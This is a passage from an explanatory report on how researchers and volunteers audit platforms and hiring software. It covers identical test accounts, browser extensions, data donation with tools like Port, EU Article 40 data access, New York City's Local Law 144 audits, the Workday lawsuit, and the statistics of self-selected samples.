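Auditors could separate these explanations by having, say, 20 accounts with the same history, settings and type of phone request a fare at the same time as 20 volunteers. Price differences among the identical accounts can come only from timing or chance. If their prices vary as much as the volunteers' prices, there is no need to suspect personal pricing. If the identical accounts are all quoted the same fare while the volunteers' base fares differ by 15%, something about the volunteers' accounts must be affecting their fares.

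The same accounts could measure the observer effect. Auditors would randomly choose some minutes to send two requests and others to send 50, then compare the average prices. If Patil is right, the average price should be higher in the minutes with 50 requests.

Repeating the whole test over several weeks would show whether the same people keep seeing higher prices. Even that would not prove that the prices depend on personal data, because a company may leave someone in a random group for weeks. To test for personal pricing, auditors would need accounts that differ in a single trait, such as how often the customer rides, as in the sock puppet audits that Sandvig and colleagues described. (Identical accounts would be just as useful for testing chatbots, which can answer differently even when one person repeats a question.)

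Chen, Mislove and Wilson ran a large test of this kind for *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*. They used 43 emulated copies of the Uber app to study surge pricing for four weeks.

These audits may be harder to run now. New accounts are a poor substitute for regular customers because both companies give new riders special discounts, so auditors would have to build up a ride history for each account. The company might also recognise the testers' accounts, which would let it show them different prices from everyone else. Derek Kravitz, who led the investigation for Consumer Reports, told The Capitol Forum that Uber had re-identified all 174 volunteers, although his team had removed their names and phone numbers. He recalled that Uber had once given city regulators in Portland a fake version of its app while it was operating there illegally.

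## Browser extensions and donated files from social media users

A test account on a social network has no real friends and only the history that its makers give it. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) notes that such accounts also lack the variety of real users.

Researchers get real users' records mainly from volunteers who either install recording software or download the file the platform holds on them and donate part of it. Recording software captures only what happens after someone installs it, and if it runs in a desktop browser, it misses everything they do in a phone app. A downloaded file can go back more than a year and include phone use, but it contains only what the company logged.

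### Recording what people see

In 2020 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, released RegretsReporter, an extension that let people flag YouTube videos they wished they had not watched. By May 2021 volunteers in 91 countries had flagged 3,362 videos, according to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report*. The most common complaints were about misinformation, violence, hate speech and scams. YouTube's recommendations had led to 71% of the reports.

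To interpret the finding that 71% of regretted videos were recommended, we need to know what share of all YouTube viewing comes from recommendations. If that share is 70%, people regret recommended videos about as often as others. If it is 40%, they regret recommended videos much more often. Mozilla (2021) also found that people in non-English-speaking countries were far more likely to encounter videos they regretted, although the volunteers chose to take part and may not be comparable across countries. Test accounts could have collected recommendations in 91 countries, but not reports of which videos people regretted watching.

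For its Citizen Browser project, The Markup, a US non-profit newsroom, paid a national panel to connect a desktop application to their Facebook accounts. The application automatically saved data from Facebook a few times a day, whether or not the person was using it. Panelists also gave their age, race, gender, location, education and political leanings (The Markup, *How We Built a Facebook Inspector*, 2021). The newsroom replaced people who dropped out, which kept the panel at around 1,000 (The Markup, *Launching Citizen Browser*).

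In January 2021 The Markup reported that very few news stories about the Capitol riot had reached both Trump and Biden voters on the panel. No test account could have shown this, because it depended on real people's friends and the pages they had followed for years. For the same reason, the finding doesn't show how much of the divide Facebook caused. Two voters with different friends would see different stories even if Facebook listed posts by date.

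The panel was better suited to checking whether Facebook kept a promise, because a few recommendations could show that it hadn't, even if the panel was unrepresentative. Facebook said in January 2021 that it would stop recommending political groups, but the panel's data showed it was still doing so six months later.

### Donating a file with Port

A downloaded file can contain private messages, searches and locations that a study has no use for. Port, an open-source tool, lets people remove this material before anything leaves their device. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) describes it as one of several such tools. A donation works like this:

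1. The participant asks the platform for a copy of their data. *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) calls this copy a data download package. The platform has to supply it under the rights of access and portability.
2. The participant opens the study's page and selects the file. A script that the researchers wrote in advance runs on the participant's own device and extracts only what the study needs. To study viewing habits, it might take the time and link of each video and ignore the messages.
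3. Port displays the extracted data for the participant to check.
4. The participant decides whether to consent to donating what is on the screen.
5. If they press the donate button, Port sends the extracted data to the researchers. The original file stays where it was.

*Privacy preserving local analysis of digital trace data* (2021) presented a prototype of this design. The design protects people well from sharing data the study doesn't need, but the review step protects them less than it appears to. *Me Among Us* (2026) notes that donors often misunderstand the implications of sharing their data, even when they can see it in a chart. Someone who scrolls through 10,000 of their own viewing times may not realise that the times reveal when they sleep.

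Researchers who filter files this way also have to know in advance what they are looking for, and the Oxford team did not know that when it first received Uber's files.

Researchers can combine donated files with recordings from a browser extension. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) used a Chrome extension to observe people during TikTok sessions and paid them another $15 to donate their activity files, which covered between 170 and 450 days. The files list the videos a person watched but don't contain them, so researchers have to find the videos separately, and the study had to exclude any that were no longer public.

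For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) collected the videos that TikTok recommended to a test account in the weeks before Germany's 2025 election. By early March, 23% of all the videos and 46% of the political ones were no longer available. This was only one account, but a study of political content that relies on old viewing histories could easily lose much of its material. Recording software avoids this problem if it saves each post as it appears.

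### How many people donate

*Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) surveyed 1,590 TikTok users, classified 27% of them as highly likely to be addicted, and invited all 1,590 to donate their TikTok files. The files would let the researchers compare people's reported habits with logs of their actual use, a comparison that test accounts could not provide. Only 430 people signed up, and 203 of them never came back, so at most 227 people, or 14% of those invited, donated their files.

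The researchers think the 203 most likely left because of privacy concerns. Some probably did, but they had already signed up knowing what the researchers wanted. They then had to find the request in TikTok's app, get the file and return to the study's website with it, and many may not have bothered. An extension for a ride-hailing study at Princeton removes some of this work by clicking Uber's download button for the participant, who then only has to upload the file.

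RegretsReporter lost even more people, although reporting a video took much less effort. About 4% of the people who installed it (1,662 of 37,380) sent in a report, according to Daily Dot's *Most videos people regretted watching on YouTube came from its recommendation algorithm*. Some of the others may have had nothing to report.

Donors probably differ from other users in how comfortable they are with technology and how much they worry about privacy. It is harder to know whether they also use the app differently. *Counting How the Seconds Count* describes its data as closely representing TikTok's audience because the participants' ages and genders were similar, but a 20-year-old who donates may still watch very different videos from a 20-year-old who refuses. The addiction study allows a better check because everyone invited to donate had already answered the same survey. If only 15% of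 donors were highly likely to be addicted, compared with 27% of everyone surveyed, the donated files would understate heavy use.

### How companies stopped the recordings

In March 2020 AlgorithmWatch, one of the groups behind the German credit-score campaign, released a browser add-on that copied volunteers' Instagram feeds. About 1,500 people installed it. From their data, AlgorithmWatch concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures showing their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians reached more people with pictures that had no text. Facebook, which owned Instagram, denied both claims and said the research was flawed, but did not list the flaws.

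In May 2021 Facebook told the group that the add-on broke its terms of service, which ban automated data collection, and violated the GDPR. It said it would have to "mov[e] to more formal engagement" if they could not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue. As a small non-profit, it could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars, so it ended the project on 13 July and deleted its data. Facebook told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it had not threatened to sue and had tried to find a way for the project to continue.

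Three weeks later, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University (NYU) researchers who ran the Ad Observatory. Their browser extension, Ad Observer, collected the political ads that Facebook showed to volunteers. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, Clark (2021), a Facebook product director, wrote that the company acted because the researchers had collected data by unauthorised means, and that it did so in line with its privacy programme under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. According to Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform*, Facebook also said the extension evaded its detection systems and collected usernames and links to profiles.

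Laura Edelson, one of the researchers, replied that the data was anonymised and came only from people who had agreed to use the extension. According to First Draft's *Facebook deals another blow to transparency over disinformation*, she added that Facebook had acted only after the team told the company they were studying links between disinformation on the platform and the Capitol riot.

The FTC denied that its order had required the shutdown. Samuel Levine, acting head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the suggestion that it had was "inaccurate", as Facebook had by then acknowledged. The order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook could still rely on its terms of service, which it had written itself.

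Armin Samii, a computer scientist who delivered for Uber Eats, told Salon (2020) that Uber had paid him for one mile on a four-mile delivery. He built UberCheats, a Chrome extension that helped couriers check whether Uber had underpaid them. Uber complained to Google on trademark grounds that people might mistake the extension for an Uber product, and Google removed it from the Chrome store, according to Vice's *Uber Shuts Down App That Told Drivers If Uber Underpaid Them*. The name makes such confusion seem unlikely. About 400 people a week were using the extension at the time. Samii told MediaPost that Google had agreed to reinstate it under the same name but had not yet done so (*Uber Gets Google To Pull UberCheats From Chrome Store*).

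Companies can also disrupt recording without objecting to it. Facebook changed its code, which temporarily made it difficult for Citizen Browser to collect data, according to Digiday's *The Markup and Mozilla will track Facebook tracking its (opted-in) users*.

### Friends and bystanders in the data

Facebook objected to the Instagram project on privacy grounds, saying that volunteers' feeds included pictures from people who had never agreed to take part. The objection is serious because a volunteer can consent to sharing their own data but not a friend's holiday photos, and a donated chat also contains the other person's messages.

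AlgorithmWatch replied that its published source code showed that its server deleted such data on arrival. That means nobody studied the friends' pictures, but the data still left the volunteer's computer. The Markup's software removed the names of panelists and their friends, and The Markup deleted the raw data after a month without anyone having looked at it. Mozilla said that NYU's extension did not collect personal posts or information about friends, according to Geek News Central's *FTC Pushes Back Against Facebook’s Removal of NYC Ad Observatory* (2021).

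The strongest protection for a donor's friends is not to collect their data, and a tool like Port can filter it out of files on the donor's device. This works well for studying ads or viewing times, but less well for studying which friends' posts Facebook puts at the top of the feed, because researchers then need some information about those posts. They could keep only each post's type and position, but then they couldn't study what the posts said.

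### What Article 40 gives researchers

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms and search engines, gives researchers two ways to get data from the companies themselves. It applies to services the European Commission designated as very large, which generally means more than 45 million users in the EU. Under Article 40(12), in force since 2023, researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public. Under Article 40(4), they can ask for internal data, but a national regulator must first approve the researchers.

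For public data, platforms mostly offer research APIs, which let a program request posts in bulk. Bekavac and Mayer checked how complete these APIs were by looking up the posts that TikTok and Instagram had recommended to their test accounts. The APIs returned about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

The Instagram figure is out of date because Meta, formerly Facebook, now gives researchers full data on more accounts. For much of the study, it did so only for accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded 49% of the posts. Meta lowered the minimum to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The current minimum would exclude only 2.5% of the same posts. Instagram Stories, which normally disappear after a day, and livestreams are still missing from the data.

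The European Commission has fined X €120 million in a decision that covered researchers' access to public data, and has made preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok. But even with a complete archive of public posts, researchers would not know which posts a particular person saw.

Internal data could fill that gap and include people who would never volunteer. Researchers have been able to apply for it since late October 2025. They must meet the seven conditions listed in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Coimisiún na Meán, the regulator in Ireland, where most of the large platforms have their EU base. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they need the specific data they ask for. A group of users or a drivers' union would therefore usually need an academic partner.

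*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a team's application for TikTok data to study paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on the day the portal opened. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of the seven conditions. The team had failed to prove they were university researchers because their documents were in the wrong language. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for some of this and say applicants should treat the process as a legal procedure, not a grant application.

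By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller. Approvals may come soon, but applicants will still have to name the data they need. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) warns that outsiders may not know enough about what a platform holds to do this. Donated files can help, because they show some of what a platform records about each user.

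So Article 40 has not yet reduced the need for donation, and Weller recommends using donation and Article 40 access together. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, reaches a similar view about the UK, where a law allows the government to set up its own access scheme, but it has not yet done so.

The EU scheme now covers more than social media and ordinary search engines. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*, so researchers can also apply for ChatGPT's data.

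## Audits of hiring systems by job applicants and volunteers

Job applicants have little to donate to an audit besides a CV and a rejection email, whereas TikTok users can donate a year of viewing history. The email rarely gives a reason, and applicants often don't know whether a person or a program made the decision. In the EU or UK, applicants could file an access request for their own scores, but not for those of other applicants.

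Applicants also have no standing group to pool records with. Shipt's shoppers had online forums and worked for the same company for months, but most people who apply for the same job never meet. They are competing with one another, and whoever gets the job has little reason to complain.

### Why a pile of rejections proves so little

Most job applications fail. In 2024 people sent more than 356 million applications through Workday, whose recruiting software many large US employers use, and employers made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. A Workday witness gave these totals in a lawsuit, as reported in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Someone who applied for 100 jobs with a 2% chance at each would have about a 13% chance of being rejected every time, even without discrimination.

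Even with every rejection pooled, an auditor can't tell whether hiring software advances men and women at different rates without knowing how many of each applied. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the auditor would have 50 rejections from men and 60 from women. The auditor would have the same counts if 100 men and 120 women had applied and the software had advanced half of each. Usually only the employer or its software supplier knows how many men and women applied.

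Auditors could avoid this problem by signing people up before they apply and recording every result, but they would need many people applying to the same employers. Audits led by applicants appear to be rare, and volunteers have mostly checked what employers publish.

### What New York City makes employers publish

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants about the tool and how to request an alternative. The employer does not have to offer an alternative unless another law requires it.

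The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. In the example above, the software advanced 50% of men and 40% of women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

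US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and its audits don't have to cover age or disability.

The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. Suppose two employers use identical software. One gives the score 60% of the weight in its decisions, and the other gives the score 30%, the interview 40% and references 30%. Only the first has to publish an audit. Applicants can't see these weights, and each employer judges for itself whether the law applies.

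### What 155 students found

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits as job seekers would. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) gave them an hour of training and a list of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report.

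Finding only 18 reports among 391 employers doesn't prove that any of them broke the law. An employer with no report may not use an automated hiring tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover the way it uses one. It may also still be waiting for an auditor, or have hidden a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a breach. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if the law covered only 20 of the employers, but 9% if it covered 200.

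The researchers also emailed the employers, with help from Consumer Reports. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used these tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. A missing report can therefore be a sign that the law has had some effect.

The researchers protected the students from any consequences by having them send no applications, so the students could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. A real job seeker takes a risk by testing an employer, much as drivers feared deactivation if they put a QR code in the car.

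The study gives better evidence on whether applicants could use the information. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages looking for an audit report, and often ran out of time. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audit reports were. None of the genuine reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

### What the published audits contain

Of the 386 impact ratios in those reports, nine were below 0.8. The tools may have produced few large disparities, but employers also had a reason to withhold bad results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for one continuing violation at $547,500 a year, while a published low ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

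Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, which covered 116 audits up to early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8.

Part of the difference comes from how the two teams counted. If one of an audit's 30 ratios is 0.75, Wright's team would count one low ratio in 30, while Gerchick's would count the whole audit as having a low result. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group fared worse than a White one, and the rest showed no clear trend.

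Missing data make the ratios less certain still. Some applicants had not given their sex or race in 83% of the audits. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have:

Selected ÷ (applied + unknown) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

Suppose 40 of 100 women advanced, and the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown. If all 20 were women and the software rejected them, the women's rate would be 40 ÷ 120, or 33%. If all 20 were women and it advanced them, the rate would be 60 ÷ 120, or 50%. With the men's rate at 50%, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.

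On these assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. This deliberately extreme case assumes that the missing applicants all belong to one group, which is unlikely. If they are split between groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure falls to 28%.

Some audits probably contain no evidence about the tool. An auditor may use invented "test data" when there are too few real records, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one report, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will be roughly equal for every large group, however biased the real tool is.

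Auditors can also combine records from several employers that use the same tool, so a company may post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### The Comptroller's test calls

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, so it relies on applicants to report breaches they usually can't see. The New York State Comptroller audited this enforcement and called it "ineffective" in December 2025.

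DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. These were not proven violations, but the gap shows that the lack of official findings was poor evidence that employers were complying.

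The department accepted most of the recommendations. According to DLA Piper, the department's commitments include interviews and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. These could show how much weight an employer gives a score, which the students could not learn from a website.

### Donated CVs and invented applicants

FINDHR, a European research project on discrimination in hiring software, asked job seekers to donate their CVs. Between June 2023 and May 2024 it received 1,139 complete submissions containing 1,211 CVs (Saldivar, Wulf and Castillo, *Data Donation*, 2025). Donors removed their names and contact details, and could answer questions about their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and any disability.

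Saldivar and colleagues call the donated CVs reasonably representative of Europe's active population, which seems generous. Spanish submissions made up 78% of the total, and half of the donors were professionals. About 17% of donors identified as LGBTQ+, compared with around 7% of people in countries such as Spain and Germany. The project had worked with minority organisations, and its advertisements asked readers whether they were worried about discrimination when looking for a job. Some of this imbalance was useful to FINDHR because existing datasets contain too few CVs from minorities.

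The researchers collected donated CVs as realistic material for making artificial ones, not to audit a hiring system in use. *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (2025) presents 1,730 artificial CVs, which developers can use to check a tool before they release it. The donated CVs can't show whether an existing tool treats anyone unfairly, because donors did not say which jobs they had applied for or what happened. AlgorithmWatch says in *Project “FINDHR”* that the project also produced free training courses for HR managers and software developers.

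Researchers can test employers directly by sending paired applications, as in the experiments with names such as Emily and Lakisha. If they assign one trait at random and send enough pairs, differences in skill or experience can't explain a gap in the replies. They also know exactly how many applications they sent for each group, which they wouldn't know if they only pooled applicants' rejections.

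Audits of hiring systems need a lot of applications. If employers reply favourably to 10% of one group and 8% of the other, the impact ratio is 0.8. Researchers would need roughly 3,200 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, or somewhat fewer if both CVs in a pair tend to get the same answer.

The invented applicants have no real references and can't attend a video interview, so the test usually covers only the first stage of hiring. It also measures the combined effect of the software and any recruiter who reads the CV, unless the researchers know that the employer rejects people automatically. The test can show a real applicant who was rejected that the employer tends to favour other people, but not what happened to their own application.

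### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit against Workday has brought together far more applicants than FINDHR did. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, filed it in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. The speed suggests automatic screening, but that could be a simple rule, such as one that rejects anyone without a work permit.

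Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that the software could have treated this as a sign of his race. His rejections alone can't show whether it did, because other parts of his CV could also explain them. A paired test could check this by submitting CVs that differ only in the college.

The judge dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but let the case proceed on "disparate impact", the theory that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Claims under California law can also proceed, partly because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

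In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to join the age discrimination claim as a group, called a collective, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked for a class action on race, sex, age and disability. Unlike a collective, a class can include everyone who fits its definition without requiring them to sign up.

Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess qualifications, not protected traits. On 10 November it opposed the class action and asked the judge to break up the collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that it is only a software vendor, that each customer decides which features to use, and that recruiters choose whom to reject. It also says there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored, sorted or screened the vast majority of the 15,000.

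Workday supports this last point by comparing the applicants' statements about 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features with those about nearly 500 that had not. The statements describe the same results from both groups, rejection or silence. This is good evidence that applicants can't tell from the result whether the software assessed them, but weak evidence that the software is fair. People joined the case because they had failed to get jobs, so their statements would describe rejection and silence even if the features had doubled the rejection rate for older applicants.

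Comparing the two groups of employers could provide a much better test. If applicants over 40 advance 90% as often as younger ones at employers with the features off, but only 70% as often at employers with them on, the software is a plausible cause of the difference. The two groups might differ in other ways, so comparing the same employer before and after it switched a feature on would also help.

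Applicants could not run this test themselves, but a court can order the companies to hand over evidence before trial, a process called discovery. The relevant records would show which features were active for each job, what score each applicant received and who reached the next stage. They might also show how Workday trains its tools. The plaintiffs say that it uses data on employers' existing staff, which could reproduce past bias, and Workday disputes this.

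Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained in discovery do not include applicants' ages, so their expert did not analyse age, although age is the basis of the collective. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. Estimating ages from graduation dates might supply some of the missing ages. Asking the 15,000 for their ages would not be enough, because a comparison also needs the ages of successful applicants.

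Judge Rita Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue individually, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Few rejected applicants could afford an expert to analyse Workday's records for a single claim.

### The credit-reporting claim against Eightfold

*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes another case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, in which the plaintiffs argue that scoring job applicants is a form of undisclosed consumer reporting. This claim does not require them to compare groups. It relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law that covers credit reports and background checks. Under this law, an employer must get a person's permission before obtaining such a report and give them a copy before turning them down because of it.

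The plaintiffs therefore have to show that Eightfold's scores count as consumer reports and that the company did not follow the rules for them, but not that the scores are biased or even wrong. In October 2026, Mills listed the case as one of two still testing how far the makers of hiring software are liable.

If the plaintiffs win, applicants could gain a right to see their scores and dispute mistakes. They could then pool their scores, as Uber's drivers pooled their files, and check whether people with similar experience but different ages scored differently. They could do this without knowing how many people applied, which they would need to know if they had only rejections, but the applicants who shared their scores might not be typical.

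## How far volunteered data can be generalised

Nearly all of these audits depend on volunteers, and companies use this to discredit the findings. Calacci and colleagues write that ride-hailing platforms often dismiss workers' evidence as "non-representative, cherry-picked examples", although only the platforms hold the complete records. The criticism is strong when applied to averages calculated from volunteers' data, but much weaker for some other claims.

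### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the error of a sample average is always the product of three quantities:

Sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome (how much it varies from person to person), and ρ is the correlation between taking part and the outcome across the whole population. If people with low pay are more likely to join, ρ is negative and the sample average is too low. The identity is plain algebra, so it holds however the sample came about, provided the values are recorded correctly, without errors such as misread screenshots.

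The Oxford study had 258 of about 100,000 Uber drivers, so f is 0.00258 and the square root is 19.7. If ρ were 0.01, the average would be off by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is the typical error for a random sample of only 26 drivers. Stockholm University's summary of Meng's paper has a shortcut for finding that sample size. Self-selection inflates the squared error by a factor of about (N − 1) × ρ², where N is the population size. For these drivers the factor is 10, and 258 ÷ 10 is about 26.

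Nobody knows the real ρ for Uber's drivers, but even a value of 0.01 can reflect quite strong selection when so few people take part. Suppose half of all drivers lost pay, and those who did were one and a half times as likely to join. The sample of 258 would then contain about 155 drivers who lost pay and 103 who didn't, so the audit would report 60% instead of 50%. The correlation between joining and losing pay would be 0.01 in this case, and only about 0.05 even if all 258 had lost pay.

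Signing up ten times as many drivers would not reduce the bias if those who lost pay were still one and a half times as likely as others to join. The estimate would still be 60%, but the usual margin of error would shrink from six percentage points to two, so the wrong answer would look more certain. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox. From a survey about the 2016 US presidential election, he estimates a correlation of −0.005 between responding and saying one would vote for Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than a random sample of 400.

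Because ρ depends on the outcome, the same volunteers can be a good sample for one question and a bad one for another. Keusch, Struminskaya and colleagues could measure this in *Data Donation as a Method to Measure Physical Activity in Older Adults* (2025) because they recruited from a panel drawn at random from the Dutch population. All 2,086 people in their study had answered a health survey, and 256 donated activity records from their phones. The share in very good or excellent health was six percentage points higher among donors than in the whole group, and the share with a high education level was 17 points higher. Yet donors were no different in chronic illness or body mass index.

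Sometimes the main outcome shows no bias. In *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?* (Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues, 2024), a study of more than 900 German Facebook users, people who donated their files reported using Facebook about as often as those who didn't.

Selection can also distort comparisons between companies. In the Dutch study, 23% of the people asked for Apple Health data donated it, but as few as 7% did for the other apps, which required more steps. A difference between two apps' users may therefore be partly due to who managed to download the file.

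### Why 1.5 million trips count as about 5,000

The Oxford study's 1.5 million trips sound like far better evidence than 258 drivers. But trips by one driver resemble one another, because the driver tends to work in the same area, at the same hours and in the same car. Another trip by that driver therefore adds less information than a trip by someone new. Statisticians use a standard formula to adjust for this:

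Effective number of trips = total trips ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of trips per driver, about 5,800, and r is the correlation between trips by the same driver. If r is 0.05, the divisor is about 292, and the 1.5 million trips carry as much information about the average trip as 5,100 independent ones.

Doubling the length of every driver's history would raise the effective number to only about 5,150, but doubling the number of drivers would double it. The effective number cannot exceed the number of drivers divided by r, however long the histories are. On the same assumption, FairFare's 76,625 Colorado rides by 45 drivers count as about 890, and Sherman's 50,000 trips by three drivers count as 60.

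The value of 0.05 for r is an assumption, and r will differ between outcomes. If r were 0.2, the Oxford trips would be equivalent to only 1,300 independent trips. The formula also treats drivers as independent of one another, although a rainy Friday in London affects the pay of everyone working there.

This adjustment deals only with chance. The 5,100 effective trips still come from 258 people who chose to join, so any bias from self-selection remains.

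### What a single receipt can prove

An audit does not need a representative sample to show that something happens. In 2019, passengers paid about $65 for a five-mile Uber trip with a stop, and the driver received about $15, according to Jalopnik, a US motoring site that saw the receipt. If the receipt is genuine, Uber kept more than 75% of at least one fare. An Uber spokesman did not dispute the case and acknowledged that drivers may earn comparatively less on longer trips at surge prices.

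One driver's receipt can't show how often a company does something, or rule out a one-off fault. A few similar receipts from unconnected drivers would make a one-off fault less likely, even if those drivers weren't typical. It is much harder to support a claim that the company never does something than a claim that it sometimes does, because the people it happens to may not have volunteered.

Jalopnik tried to estimate Uber's average share of fares from a sample of 14,756. Some drivers submitted single fares through a web form, and others emailed every fare from a period of months. Uber kept 35% of the total across all the fares, but an average of 29.6% among drivers who sent complete records. Drivers using the form could pick their worst trips, and the fares they submitted came disproportionately from surge periods and smaller markets. Asking for complete records prevents drivers from selecting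 trips, but they still choose whether to take part.

Even the lower figure was well above the 19% that Uber reported to investors for the second quarter of 2019. But Uber's figure was worldwide, and the company declined to give one for the US, so the gap doesn't measure the bias in Jalopnik's sample. The bias could even be in the opposite direction. Marshall Steinbaum, an economist at the University of Utah, told Jalopnik that drivers who keep careful records are probably the savviest, and so the hardest to underpay.

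### Comparing people with themselves

Changes in the same person's pay are more robust than averages across people. If volunteers have always earned less than other drivers, comparing their pay before and after a new pay rule cancels out that difference. But the comparison leaves out newcomers, who have no earlier pay to compare. Binns and colleagues report that newcomers earned more per hour than established Uber drivers after dynamic pricing began.

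But the comparison is biased if people join because their pay fell. The Oxford team used files that Uber sent between October 2023 and December 2024, after the new pricing had begun, so drivers could have signed up in response to it. An audit that recruits people before a change avoids this problem, because nobody yet knows whose pay will fall.

Auditors who recruit afterwards can at least calculate how strong the selection would have to be to explain their result:

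Losers ÷ others in the sample = (losers ÷ others in the population) × how many times likelier losers were to join

Of the 114 drivers whom the Oxford team could follow throughout, 93 lost pay and 21 did not, a ratio of 4.4. If only half of all comparable drivers had lost pay, those who did would have had to be 4.4 times as likely as the others to end up in the sample. That is possible, but it is a large difference. Self-selection could more easily explain the Shipt result. If only one shopper in five had lost pay, those who did would have had to be 2.9 times as likely as the others to join, which is quite believable during a pay dispute.

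People who leave create the opposite bias. The group of 114 excludes anyone who gave up driving because the pay had become too low.

Self-selection may also distort relationships between variables less than it distorts averages. *How Representative Are Data Donations?* (Bruns, 2026) reports a talk by Ernesto de León, whose team invited about 4,600 members of a representative Dutch sample to donate data. The 500 or so who did were better educated and more trusting of science than the rest. Even so, the links between people's characteristics and their use of news, social media and search engines were often similar in both groups, although a few changed direction. An audit can therefore more safely estimate the relationship between how many jobs drivers accept and how much they earn than it can estimate drivers' average earnings.

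### New York's couriers, surveyed and subpoenaed

From December 2020 to April 2021, organisers ran a worker-led survey of 500 food couriers in New York City for Cornell University and the Workers' Justice Project, a local worker centre. They recruited in dozens of public places where couriers gather. *Essential but Unprotected* (Figueroa, Guallpa and colleagues, 2021) describes the sample as "very close to being representative". The city later obtained company records that make it possible to check the survey.

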